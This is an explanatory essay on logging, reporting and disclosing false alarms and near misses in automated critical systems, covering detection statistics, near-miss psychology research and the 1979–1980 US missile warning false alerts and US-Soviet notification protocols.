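# Logging and disclosing false alarms and near misses in automated critical systems

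## What false alarms and near misses are, and what a record of them can show

Nuclear reactors, airliners, hospital wards, stock exchanges and missile warning networks depend on automated systems that monitor for danger and sometimes act on it. These systems raise far more alerts than there are emergencies. Many alerts are false, and staff resolve many of the true ones before anyone is harmed. Because these events cause no harm, it is not obvious whether the operator should forget them, record them, report them to a regulator or tell the public. Aviation and nuclear power have had detailed reporting rules for decades, while companies that build AI systems are still working theirs out.

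Suppose a chemical plant stores a toxic gas in a tank. A detector beside the tank samples the air once a minute and sounds a horn in the control room when the reading passes a set level. The horn is an *alert*, a signal from an automated system that a dangerous condition may be present. If steam from a cleaning hose sets it off and no gas is leaking, the alert is a *false alarm*. If a valve does leak but a technician closes it before anyone walks into the gas, the event is a *near miss*, meaning that it could have caused harm but a safeguard, a person or chance prevented it. If the gas injures a worker, the event is an *accident*.

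False alarms can be dangerous too. An operator who believes the horn might start venting the tank towards a busy road, and a colleague might stop him just in time. This is a *near-miss alert*, because the alert was false but could have led to a harmful response. The term also covers the leaking valve, where the alert was true and the staff dealt with the leak before it caused harm.

An *incident* is an event serious enough to meet a rule's reporting threshold, and thresholds differ. If the law makes a plant report any leak above 50 kilograms, a leak of 60 kilograms is an incident and a leak of 40 is not, even if the smaller one came closer to killing someone. Definitions also vary between fields. The International Civil Aviation Organization's definition, quoted in Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder*, includes any occurrence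 short of an accident that affected or could have affected safe operation. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) uses "incident" for both near misses and harmful events, and notes that there was no agreed definition of the term for AI as of July 2025. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) counts as near misses only good outcomes that depended on chance, which excludes last-minute rescues. A count of near misses therefore means little unless the reader knows which definition was used.

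Logging, reporting and disclosure are also different activities. A *log* is a time-stamped record that the system or its operator makes as events happen, such as the detector's file of readings. A *report* is an account of an event that goes to someone with a duty or mandate to review it, such as the plant's safety manager. *Disclosure* means telling people outside the operator, such as neighbours, a regulator or other plants with the same detector. A letter to a government inspector is both a report and a disclosure. But many operators log everything and report little of it, or report only internally.

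### Detectors and rare events

Each minute, the detector produces one of four outcomes.

| | Horn sounds | Horn stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Gas is leaking | Hit | Miss |
| No gas is leaking | False alarm | Correct silence |

A gas sensor's readings are usually low in clean air, but steam or a failing circuit can raise them. During a leak they are usually high, but a draught can carry the gas away from the sensor. The two ranges overlap, and engineers have to set the alert level somewhere in the overlap. Lowering the level catches more weak leaks but also causes more false alarms from steam. Only a better sensor or a second source of information can reduce both missed leaks and false alarms at once.

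This trade is much harsher than it looks when real leaks are rare. Suppose a detector checks for leaks once a minute, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false alert at each check. Suppose also that a real leak occurs once a century and the detector catches 99% of leaks. The plant would get about 53 false alerts a year, or about one a week. Over a century, that makes 5,256 false alerts against 0.99 expected real ones. Any one alert would therefore have about a 1 in 5,300 chance of being real, and an operator who assumed every alert was false would probably be right for an entire career.

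Now suppose the owners want to catch 99.9% of leaks. If readings in clean air and readings during a leak follow bell curves of the same width, lowering the alert level enough to do this raises false alerts from 53 a year to about 820, and the plant catches about one extra leak every 11,000 years.

Adding a second detector helps more. If the horn sounds only when two such detectors agree, and their errors are independent, false alerts drop to about one every two centuries and about two in three alerts are real, though the detection rate falls to 98%. These figures depend on the errors being independent, and one steam hose can fool both sensors. A record of earlier false alarms is probably the easiest way to find out whether the detectors fail together.

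The record has to include more than the alerts, which cover only the left-hand column of the table. A file of alerts omits misses, and correct silences appear only if the log keeps every reading. Without the correct silences, nobody can turn a count of false alarms into a rate.

### Why a clean history proves little

When accidents are rare, the fact that a plant's tank has never hurt anyone is weak evidence that it is safe. If the chance of an accident in any year is *p*, the chance of *n* clean years in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 5% gives a *p* of about 3/*n*, which is the 95% upper bound on the yearly chance of an accident after *n* years without one. This is called the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues urged the rule, which they credit to the statistician Hanley, on surgeons who were reporting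 complication rates of zero for keyhole operations. They recommend it for *n* above 30.

After 40 years without an accident at the plant, the upper bound on its accident rate is 7.5% a year, or about one accident every 13 years. Showing at the same confidence level that accidents happen less than once a century would take 300 accident-free years, with the same equipment and habits throughout.

Mistaking the upper bound for a best guess causes its own problems. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious 95% bounds can backfire when analysts carry them into later decisions, and recommends starting from all the other information available. Near misses are an obvious source of that information because there are more of them.

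Suppose the plant logged 60 leaks in those 40 years and staff stopped every one in time. That is 1.5 leaks a year, and the rule of three puts the chance of a leak becoming an accident below 3/60, or 5%. Multiplying the two gives 7.5% a year, the same bound the plant had before. Counting the near misses has added nothing, because the 60 stopped leaks and the 40 years without an accident are the same evidence. The count becomes useful when someone can use other evidence to estimate the chance of a leak becoming an accident. If the staff have drilled the shut-off procedure 600 times without a failure, the bound on that chance falls to 0.5% and the yearly bound to 0.75%, provided the drills resemble real leaks. Nuclear regulators do a more elaborate version of this calculation for *precursors*, events that complete part of a known path to an accident.

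Sandman (2014) makes much the same point in *Interpreting Near Misses*, without the algebra. Someone who knows how often a given kind of near miss leads to an accident should treat more near misses as more danger, but someone who doesn't know can reasonably take each harmless one as a sign that accidents rarely follow. Sandman, a risk communication consultant, suspects that safety professionals reason in the first way and nearly everyone else in the second, though he had found no study that tested this. He also describes a problem with hindsight. After a tank explodes, investigators look for its earlier near misses and almost always find some, but nobody has catalogued the near misses of the tanks that did not explode. A log of near misses at all the tanks, kept before anyone knows the outcome, would at least make it possible to compare the two groups.

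Even good counts can be hard to interpret. Georgetown University's account describes one month of surveillance data from four US airports. No aircraft collided on a taxiway, but on 40 occasions aircraft came within three seconds of a possible collision. Atlanta had the most, with 21 in 253,360 aircraft interactions. Memphis had 5 in 16,433, a rate more than three times Atlanta's. The researchers who cite these figures ask whether frequent close passes mean that an airport is dangerous or that its controllers are good at running aircraft close together, which cannot be determined from the counts.

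### Heinrich's triangle

For much of the twentieth century, safety practitioners took their ratio of no-injury accidents to injuries from a single book, *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931). In it, H. W. Heinrich, a pioneer of the field, estimated that out of 330 accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and 1 causes a major or lost-time injury. Practitioners drew the figures as a triangle, and many concluded that reducing the no-injury accidents at the base would reduce the major injuries at the tip in proportion.

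Manuele (2011), in *Reviewing Heinrich*, looked for the research behind Heinrich's triangle and could not find it. He then compared the four editions of Heinrich's book and found that they differ. In the first, all 330 accidents "have the same cause". The second instead calls them accidents of the same kind, and the third adds that they involve the same person. Heinrich explained none of these changes. The fourth edition, published 28 years after the first, is the first to mention a study of over 5,000 cases. By the book's ratio, that study would have required files on more than 4,500 accidents that injured nobody, and Manuele doubts that such files existed. He also notes that Heinrich counted any case reported to an insurer or a state compensation commissioner as a "major injury". Most of these were not even fractures, so the triangle never gave a ratio for deaths.

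Manuele's other evidence comes from US insurance data. Between 1999 and 2003, workers' compensation claims below 2,000 dollars fell about three times as much as claims of 10,000 to 50,000 dollars, and about five times as much as claims above 50,000. These figures count against the idea that small and large claims fall equally. They do not show that small events carry no information about large ones, since testing that would require data on individual workplaces.

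*Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018) used such data from 27,446 US mines for 2000 to 2012, with 668 cases of a mine having at least one death in a year. Yorio and Moore tested whether a mine's less serious events in one year predicted a death there in the next. Each type of event did when tested on its own. The table gives the change in the odds of at least one death the next year for each additional event.

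| Event in the previous year | Taken alone | After controls for hours worked and the other event types |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.6 times | 1.37 times |
| Injury with lost or restricted days | 10% higher | No significant effect |
| Other reportable injury | 19% higher | No significant effect |
| Reportable event without injury | 8% higher | 2% higher |

Much of the raw association therefore reflects size, because bigger mines have more incidents of every kind. After the controls, events without injury kept a small effect while ordinary injuries lost theirs, which is not what one would expect from the triangle. A likely reason is that US mines have to report only certain kinds of events without injury, including unplanned roof falls, fires that burn for more than 30 minutes, explosions and hoist failures, any of which could kill. Manuele, despite his criticism, accepts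 that frequent events may predict severe ones where a high energy source is present. Near misses seem worth collecting when someone has first worked out which kinds could lead to a disaster.

### How people respond to near misses

A record helps only if the people who read it treat near misses as warnings, and it seems they mostly do not. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had ended in success, a near miss or failure. The manager with the near miss got about the same ratings as the successful one, and only the manager whose mission failed got significantly different ratings.

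Their second set of studies looked at what people do next. Participants ran the daily operations of a simulated vehicle whose wheels could be damaged. In one experiment, according to Dillon and Tinsley's online supplement, both groups saw the same failure data, and one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. Near-miss information made people more likely to choose the riskier option. They felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure, which counts against an explanation Dillon and Tinsley considered, that people were sensibly learning from experience. Sandman's argument for reassurance, that the ratio is unknown, hardly applies either, because the participants had the failure data.

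Experts also seem to be reassured by near misses. In a follow-up study on floods and hurricanes, described in Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security*, both risk analysts and members of the public chose less flood insurance after a near miss, and some chose none. The way a near miss is presented matters somewhat more than expertise. Dillon and Tinsley (2015), in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, found that people took fewer precautions after reading about a near miss with no bad consequences, but not after one with conspicuous damage. But according to Sandman's summary of the research, stressing how close the disaster came only brings people back to about where they would have been with no near-miss information.

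These are mostly choices about imagined hazards, and real behaviour may differ. Dillon's own article *Close encounters* cites a 1998 study of South Carolina residents. Hurricane Bertha had missed them in 1996, before Hurricane Fran threatened them later that year. The study found no "cry wolf" effect on evacuation.

According to Georgetown University, Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley studied US airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found that they learned from near misses only in recognised categories that had already caused accidents. The airlines tended not to learn from other warnings. Steep, fast approaches to a short runway at Burbank, California, had worked before, but on March 5, 2000, Southwest Flight 1455 came in that way and crashed through a metal fence onto a street. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) argue, without new measurements, that they expect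 something similar with AI systems, because satisfactory use builds trust faster than the evidence warrants and severe failures are too rare to correct it.

Attitudes also affect what gets recorded. According to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014), Madsen examined two decades of anomalies on NASA's unmanned flights and found that the agency was less likely to record near misses when its safety climate was weak. A falling count can therefore mean that an organisation has become either safer or more careless.

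It is still not obvious that operators should record everything. Storage is cheap, but skilled staff must review the entries, and their time is expensive. Two hundred detectors like the one in the example would produce about 29 false alerts a day, enough to hide the few alerts that matter and to cause *alarm fatigue*, in which people who hear too many alerts respond more slowly or not at all. A written report of a near miss can also become evidence against the person who wrote it, and Wei and Heim point out that the prospect of fines can deter the people a voluntary reporting system relies on.

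## False alerts in the US missile warning system, 1979 to 1980

In 1979, officers in the US missile warning system wanted evidence from two different kinds of sensor before they believed an attack was under way. Infrared satellites were used to detect the heat of rocket motors, and ground radars were supposed to pick up the missiles minutes later. Other sources of heat in the atmosphere or on the ground can cause a false satellite detection, but they should not produce a radar track.

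After two false alerts, the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee asked Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater to investigate. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) explains that the sensors served four command posts. The main one was NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defence command, inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. The others were the Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and an alternate centre in Maryland. The satellites and the coastal radars that looked for submarine-launched missiles sent their data directly to all four. The remaining radars reported only to NORAD, whose computers analysed everything and passed the results on. An officer at SAC therefore had two independent displays of a submarine attack, but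 only NORAD's version of the data from the northern radars.

A land-based Soviet missile would have taken about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine could have taken much less. The command posts handled an alert in up to three telephone conferences. In a *missile display conference*, duty officers at the four posts compared their data until NORAD's commander judged whether there was a threat. If he thought there might be, a *threat assessment conference* brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and started measures to protect the forces. A *missile attack conference* would have added the President. The senators seem to have left out another stage. *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979) mentions a "NUCFLASH" call that would have brought in the defence secretary and the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. William Odom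 was Brzezinski's military assistant and took part in several of these calls.

Hart and Goldwater published the following counts.

| | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Routine missile display conferences | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display conferences on possible threats to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment conferences | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack conferences | 0 | 0 |

Some routine conferences were not false alarms, because officers also held them when someone repositioned a sensor and it might give odd readings. The number of routine conferences rose from about four a day to about twelve. The senators do not explain the rise, but they say that setting the satellites to catch every launch without overwhelming the staff was "a continuing problem".

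Real objects triggered two of the four threat assessment conferences. On 3 October 1979, a radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon misidentified a falling rocket body as a submarine-launched missile. Odom received a call at 4 a.m. and heard NORAD repeat that it had high confidence in the system and that the missile would land 150 nautical miles off the coast. The Pentagon's duty officer considered making the NUCFLASH call but did not, because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. In March 1980, the Soviet Union fired missiles from the Kuril Islands in a training exercise, and the projected impact area of one included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Hart and Goldwater count four missiles. Odom (1980) wrote in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that there were two, that they landed in Kamchatka, and that the call lasted five minutes.

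The other two conferences, on 9 November 1979 and 3 June 1980, began inside NORAD's own equipment.

### The test data of 9 November 1979

NORAD was testing its new computer system, 427M, with software that simulated a Soviet attack. On 9 November 1979, some of the simulation reached the live warning display, and the system automatically sent it to the other command posts.

In *NORAD False Alarm*, Odom (1979) forwarded an explanation that Defence Secretary Harold Brown had written for President Carter. NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the attack was false, so they began mass-raid procedures, and the Pentagon called a threat assessment conference. Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed that something was wrong. NORAD's display showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles, but the satellites and radars were working normally and detecting nothing.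 By Brown's account, the conference dismissed the attack in under six minutes. Meanwhile, ten fighters had taken off, and so had the airborne command post from which a president could direct a nuclear war, without the President aboard.

Accounts of those minutes differ. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes between the first test data and NORAD's assessment that there was no attack, whereas Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* (1985) reports that NORAD noticed and corrected the error in three minutes. The National Security Archive puts the number of missiles on the screens at 1,400. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, missile crews went to their highest readiness and bomber crews boarded their aircraft, but Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that nobody had raised the readiness of any nuclear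 force. Although Brown had a reason to be reassuring, his account is probably more reliable on this point because he gave it in a top secret memo within two weeks of the event.

The best-known story about that day, and the hardest to check, comes from the memoirs of Robert Gates, who heard it from Brzezinski. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reprints it. In his account, Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to report 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling the President when Odom called a third time to say that the other warning systems had detected nothing. Brown's memo does not mention any of this, and three calls with a rising count are hard to reconcile with officers seeing contradictions within a minute.

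Nobody established exactly how the test data got out. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape, which the Archive calls a distortion. NORAD set up a review board that its commander, Hartinger (1980), compared to an aircraft accident board. After four months of tests, the board could not reproduce the failure, and Hartinger did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing but was refused for lack of funds. Brown had already assured Carter that a ban on connecting the test computer without warning had eliminated the risk of a repeat.

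But test data was treated as real again within four months. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes two cases in March. On 5 March the computer of a radar that was not yet in service processed a simulated target as real. On 6 March an operator in Australia put a switch in the wrong position and sent test data as real. A general was watching both tests, the participants in the second had 72 hours' notice, and officers recognised both errors at once. This time the warning to everyone concerned worked, although test data was still not kept separate from real data.

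### The faulty chip of May and June 1980

The next false alerts came from the filler messages that NORAD's computers constantly sent to the other command posts to check that the lines were open. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, but with zeros for the number of missiles. In 1980 a 46-cent chip failed in the device that assembled them and began replacing some of the zeros with twos at random, so different command posts received different numbers. NORAD's own display received its data by another route and never showed the false missiles.

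The fault first appeared on 28 May. In the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Brown told Carter that SAC's display had shown 2,020 missiles for six seconds, while 9,000 had appeared at the alternate command centre for a similarly short time. Nobody took precautions, because the numbers vanished too quickly. NORAD began a technical investigation but had not found the cause when the fault returned six days later.

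On 3 June the false numbers lasted much longer. Hart and Goldwater put the start at about 2:26 a.m. Washington time. The table gives minutes since SAC's first false display because it combines Brown's timings with those in *3/6 June False Indications* by Budura (1980), a NORAD officer who used a different clock.

| Minutes | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's display shows 2 submarine-launched missiles, then 200 |
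| 2 | SAC sends bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start engines |
| 6 | SAC's display shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 12 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 submarine-launched missiles |
| 14 | The Pentagon opens a missile display conference |
| 15 | NORAD assesses the data as false |
| 24 | The Pentagon upgrades the call to a threat assessment conference |
| 26 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
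| 32 | The conference ends |
| 33 | SAC ends its alert |

At one point the Pentagon's display showed 220 missiles as having already landed. The President's airborne command post, at Andrews Air Force Base near Washington, taxied into position for take-off. According to the White House fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) circulated two days later, the missiles had disappeared from the Pentagon's screens by then, and a senior officer told the crew to wait. The Pacific aircraft stayed in the air for several hours, according to the Archive's summary of that command's history.

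NORAD then tried to reproduce the fault by returning its computers to their 3 June configuration, with a software trap installed to catch the error. The trap did not stop false numbers from reaching the displays on the afternoon of 6 June, when SAC's display showed 2,000 missiles, the Pentagon's showed 6 and the alternate centre's showed 2,020. SAC sent its crews to their aircraft a second time. A missile display conference opened two minutes after the first false numbers appeared and closed two minutes later. The false numbers continued for another ten minutes, and SAC stood down three minutes after they stopped.

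Hart and Goldwater treat this as having reproduced the fault. In July, however, Brown told Carter that NORAD could not make the suspect chip fail again in tests. Four separate analyses ruled out tarnish on the chip's pins. Stray twos also don't obviously explain the 9,000 missiles displayed on 28 May. The chip is still the most likely cause, because all three displays appeared with the same computer configuration and most of the numbers contained only twos and zeros.

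### The messages that nobody counted

Hart and Goldwater wrote that all 3,703 routine conferences in their table resulted either from something physical that a sensor had detected or from a change to the sensors. They added that computers and communications equipment could also send out false information, but that nobody had kept records of such cases before June 1980. NORAD's spokesmen thought they happened perhaps two or three times a year.

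This seems to me the most important finding in their report. NORAD knew exactly how many conferences its sensors had caused, but it had no count of the kind of failure that caused half of its threat assessment conferences. In most of the counted events, the system worked as designed. A satellite detected a heat source, officers conferred, and NORAD's commander ended the call. The uncounted events were faults, and they bypassed the main safeguard, because comparing two kinds of sensor cannot verify a message that came from neither.

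NORAD had some warning of this 17 months before the test data reached the live display. Odom (1978) told Brzezinski in *Daily Report Item* that a threat assessment conference on 21 June 1978 had ended after seven minutes, when NORAD found a computer mistake in a North Dakota radar's system.

Odom's note and the memos on the two errors of March 1980 survive, so "no records" cannot mean that nothing was written down about such events. There was no series of records, kept in one place and in one format, that someone could search for patterns. The March memos also seem to conflict with the senators' statement about the routine conferences, because both errors led to missile display conferences and neither began with a sensor detecting anything. However, NORAD may have filed them under possible threats or changes to the sensors.

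The June investigation shows how comparing a series of false alerts can help identify a fault. Budura noted that the displays of 28 May, 3 June and 6 June all involved the same computer configuration, showed different numbers at different centres at different times, and jumped suddenly to totals such as 200, 2,000 and 2,020. NORAD concluded from this that a chip on a transmitter board had failed. But it had three examples in ten days and the defence secretary's full attention. Nobody can now find out whether the same board had caused false missiles to appear for a few seconds in 1979.

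The estimate of two or three a year also looks low. Declassified documents describe six occasions in the seven months to 6 June 1980 when false data came from inside the system: the test data in November 1979, the two errors in March and the three false displays caused by the chip. The comparison is rough, because NORAD's spokesmen were talking about random failures, not tests, three of the six had the same cause, and NORAD was trying to trigger the last one. But the six include only cases that reached senior officials, so the full number may be higher.

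### Repairs, and how close it came

The false alerts led to a long list of changes, most of which Hart and Goldwater describe.

- NORAD changed the filler message so that it reports only the state of the line and has no space for a number of missiles.
- It added a display of what it was sending to the other command posts. Until then its staff had no means of seeing their own outgoing messages.
- New software traced each message through the system to check that what went out matched what had gone in, and an alarm sounded at NORAD whenever a real attack warning left the building.
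- SAC's duty officer, whose orders had been to alert the crews on any indication of attack, now had to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data under most conditions.
- The command posts kept a telephone line open to one another, so that one could immediately tell the others that a display was false.

NORAD also switched to a backup computer with different hardware and software, and engineers checked more than 3,000 wires. It finally got its separate test facility, which began work in September 1980. Approvals that normally took 12 to 18 months took less than two. In *Defensive Watch*, an Air Force officer wrote that the computers passed an exhaustive test that November and had "performed flawlessly since". The Archive's collection cites the nuclear analyst Bruce Blair as saying that warning failures continued after 1980 but no longer caused the forces to raise their readiness. Both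 accounts could be true if the officer meant only NORAD's main computers.

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States was "in no way" close to nuclear war in June 1980. They argued that the machines had failed but the system as a whole had worked, because trained people recognised the error and only people could order a response. They also thought SAC was right to start its bombers' engines. Bombers on the ground have only a few minutes to escape an attack, and crews can shut the engines down.

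They have a good case on the main point. The false missiles never led to a missile attack conference, and even after crews had started their engines, senior leaders would have had to make several more decisions before an attack. But the officers' actions are harder to defend than their judgement. According to Brown, the duty officers knew from the beginning that the alert was probably false, because the sensor displays beside the bad numbers were blank. The Pentagon nevertheless upgraded its call to a threat assessment conference nine minutes after NORAD had assessed the data as false. Hart and Goldwater explain that this was done to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. If so, it was an odd choice, because a threat assessment conference automatically triggers protective measures, and an aircraft took off as a result of this one. Three days later, when the fault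 was known and NORAD was trying to reproduce it, SAC sounded the alarm again and kept its crews in their aircraft for 13 minutes after the conference had closed. The checklists seem to have had no step for a display that nobody believed, and apparently nobody felt free to improvise.

The senators noticed "an air of confusion" after the officers had decided the data were wrong, and asked whether the command posts could have handled a real attack that followed a stream of false numbers. Brown also told Carter that repeated false alarms must not lead anyone to ignore a real one. Making SAC wait for confirmation reduces needless alerts, but it also uses up some of the few minutes the bombers have to take off.

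The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose argument the Archive's collection summarises, was less reassured. He argued that the same false data could have had a worse outcome during a crisis, or if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time. He also thought that by blaming a cheap chip or a wrong tape, defence officials had avoided asking why one fault could spread so far through the system. Brown's memos show that in November 1979 he found the episode reassuring overall, much as the participants in Dillon and Tinsley's experiments were reassured by near misses. But by 7 June 1980 he was telling Carter that the new alerts had further weakened his confidence in the computers and that the situation was very serious.

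### What the public learned

Under the disclosure policy at the end of the 7 June memo, officials would be "brutally honest internally" but would carry out the repairs with "a minimum of publicity". One of Brown's reasons was that repeated incidents could damage Soviet perceptions of US command and control. Moscow had already complained about the November alert. The unclassified version of Hart and Goldwater's report, which the Senate committee printed that October, covers 3 and 6 June in detail but does not mention 28 May. According to the Archive, the public did not learn of the May display until Brown's memo was released more than 30 years later.

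Yearly counts did become public for a while. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) uses counts of missile display conferences for 1977 to 1983, taken from a 1985 thesis and a 1986 journal article. They range from 43 to 255 a year. One of the seven figures is 78, the same as Hart and Goldwater's count of possible threats in 1979, so the series evidently leaves out the routine conferences. Barrett and colleagues, citing a 1988 article by Lyle Anderson, write that NORAD has chosen not to release its false alarm rates since the mid-1980s. They report no official reason. Brown's wish for little publicity may suggest one, but he was writing several years earlier, about repairs.

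### Estimating the risk of war from the counts

Barrett and colleagues built a *fault tree* to estimate how likely the United States or Russia is to launch missiles in response to a false alarm. A fault tree is a diagram that starts from a disaster and works back to the combinations of events that could cause it. In the simplest branch, a false alarm reaches the level of a threat assessment conference, officers promote it to a missile attack conference, and the leader decides to launch. The yearly rate of launches along a branch is the yearly rate of false alarms multiplied by the probability of each later step. Adding the rates for all the branches gives a total rate *x*, and the chance of at least one launch in *t* years is 1 − e^(−*xt*).

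The model assumes that during a crisis even an ordinary missile display conference becomes dangerous if officers cannot resolve it before the leader has to decide. If conferences last *y* minutes on average and the leader has *w* minutes to decide, the chance of running out of time is e^(−*w*/*y*). For a land-based attack on the United States in a crisis, the model's central value for *w* is about 20 minutes. With conferences averaging 3.5 minutes, the chance is 0.3%. For a submarine attack, which leaves about three and a quarter minutes, it is 40%.

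The later steps are difficult to estimate because they have almost never happened. For an event that has not occurred in *n* opportunities, Barrett and colleagues use an average probability of 1/(*n* + 2). They know of one false alarm that reached a leader, a 1995 Russian alert over a Norwegian research rocket, and it did not lead to a launch. With *n* equal to 1, the model gives an average chance of one in three that a leader who faces such an alarm in calm times will launch. They have no cases from a crisis, so *n* is 0 and the average chance is one in two.

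In the June 2013 preprint, which differs considerably from the published version, these assumptions give a mean risk of 2% a year and a median of 0.9%, with a 90% range of 0.02% to 7%. If leaders would never believe an alarm in calm times, the mean falls to 1% and the median to 0.3%. The historical record is only a weak test of these estimates. At 2% a year, there would be a 47% chance of getting through the 37 years to 2012 without a launch, and Barrett and colleagues calculate that those years rule out only rates above about 8%.

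The number of conferences also affects the result less than one might expect. A simplified calculation uses only the US threat assessment conferences, with averages instead of full distributions. The model's data contain six in seven years, or 0.86 a year, which amounts to about 32 in 37 years. None reached the President, so the formula gives the next one a chance of about 1 in 34 of reaching him, and the expected rate of alarms that reach him is 2.5% a year. With twice as many conferences the rate would be 2.6%, and with half as many 2.4%. The count alone hardly changes the answer, as with the plant's 60 stopped leaks. It matters more in the full model, but Barrett and colleagues still find that reducing false alarms cuts the estimated risk less than proportionally.

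This at least limits the effect of errors in the counts, which probably contain one. The series shows either zero or two threat assessment conferences in every year, but Odom called the conference of 21 June 1978 the third that year.

The model has other, more serious weaknesses. It treats Russia's warning system as equivalent to the American one and, for lack of newer figures, assumes that alarm rates have not changed much since 1983. It bases the frequency of crises largely on the Cuban missile crisis. It also assumes that false alarms occur independently of one another, but in 1980 one chip caused three in ten days. A cluster like that during a crisis would be far more dangerous than the same number spread over a year. Barrett and colleagues advise readers to give the specific outputs less weight than the ranges and trends.

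The model is more useful for comparing remedies, because some of its errors cancel out. If both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, and could convince each other that they had, the median risk would fall from 0.9% to 0.3% a year, because leaders would have more time to find out that an alarm was false. Keeping both forces at lower readiness half the time would lower the median risk to 0.5%.

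## What nuclear rivals tell each other about false alarms

A country can check whether a missile alert is false by asking the apparent attacker. The United States and the Soviet Union prepared for this in 1971 by signing the Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War. Each side must notify the other immediately if its missile warning systems detect unidentified objects, or if it sees signs of interference with those systems or their communications. The duty applies only if the event could create a risk of nuclear war, and in practice the side with the alert decides whether it does. Other articles cover accidents that might detonate a nuclear weapon, and planned missile launches that go beyond a country's own territory in the other's direction.

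### Six coded messages

Both governments expected to send urgent notices over the hotline, which was a set of teletype circuits, not a telephone. According to the Department of Defense's *Communications Between the US and USSR in Time of Crisis* (1977), a message of two or three sentences could reach Moscow within five minutes if the President approved it during an emergency conference. Soviet messages arrived in Russian, and translating an official one had taken about ten minutes. That is slow compared with the flight time of a missile from a nearby submarine. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), Colonel Odom wondered how to use the "remaining four or five minutes" during the false alert of 3 October 1979.

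A protocol signed in September 1976, which took effect the following March, cut the delay. The sender transmits only a code word and a number, and the receiver looks up the full text, which both sides have agreed on in advance.

| Message | Situation | What the full text offers or asks |
|---|---|---|
| ATOM 111 | An accident or unexplained event may have detonated a nuclear weapon | Details follow |
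| ATOM 222 | The sender's warning system has detected unidentified objects | Requests urgent clarification |
| ATOM 333 | The sender has detected interference with its warning system or communications | Requests urgent clarification |
| ATOM 444 | The sender's missile, without a nuclear weapon, has strayed or may stray abroad | Details follow |
| ATOM 555 | After an unexplained nuclear incident, the sender might misread the receiver's actions | Requests urgent clarification |
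| ATOM 666 | After an unexplained nuclear incident, the receiver might misread the sender's actions | Details follow |

A country that receives a request for clarification must urgently send the relevant information it has. In the other messages, it includes whatever information it considers necessary.

The two messages about warning systems are questions about something outside the sender's equipment, so neither fits a false alarm that starts inside it. When NORAD's test data reached the live displays in November 1979, no sensor had detected an object and nobody had interfered with the system. ATOM 666 is the closest match, but it applies only if fighters taking off in response to a computer error count as an "unexplained nuclear incident". The protocol was also little known, and the National Security Archive thinks it may have been entirely secret until 2013.

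### The Soviet complaint of 1979

There is no sign that Washington told Moscow about the November alert before newspapers reported it. On 13 November, two days after the first press reports, the Soviet ambassador brought Secretary of State Cyrus Vance an oral message from Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev. In the text that Vance (1979) passed to President Carter, Brezhnev called the false signal "fraught with a tremendous danger". He objected that, according to the reports, nobody had informed the President or the defence secretary. He said such errors had to be excluded "not 99, but all 100 per cent".

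The Soviet warning system had made much the same mistake at least twice in the previous two years. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) describes a senior party official's visit to a radar site in the Far East on 13 January 1978. To show him how the system worked, the commander ran the combat computer in training mode without telling his superiors. The simulated Chinese attack set off an alarm at every higher command centre, including the General Staff's, and officers cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the projected impact. In March 1979, the system mistook a US missile trajectory used for calibration for a real one.

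Brezhnev did not mention either case, and may not have known about them. But the two cases suggest a practical reason for disclosure, apart from diplomacy. Both countries ran warning computers that could confuse simulated attacks with real ones, and each discovered this separately. A Soviet account of the 1978 alarm could have strengthened NORAD's case for the separate test computer it had been refused.

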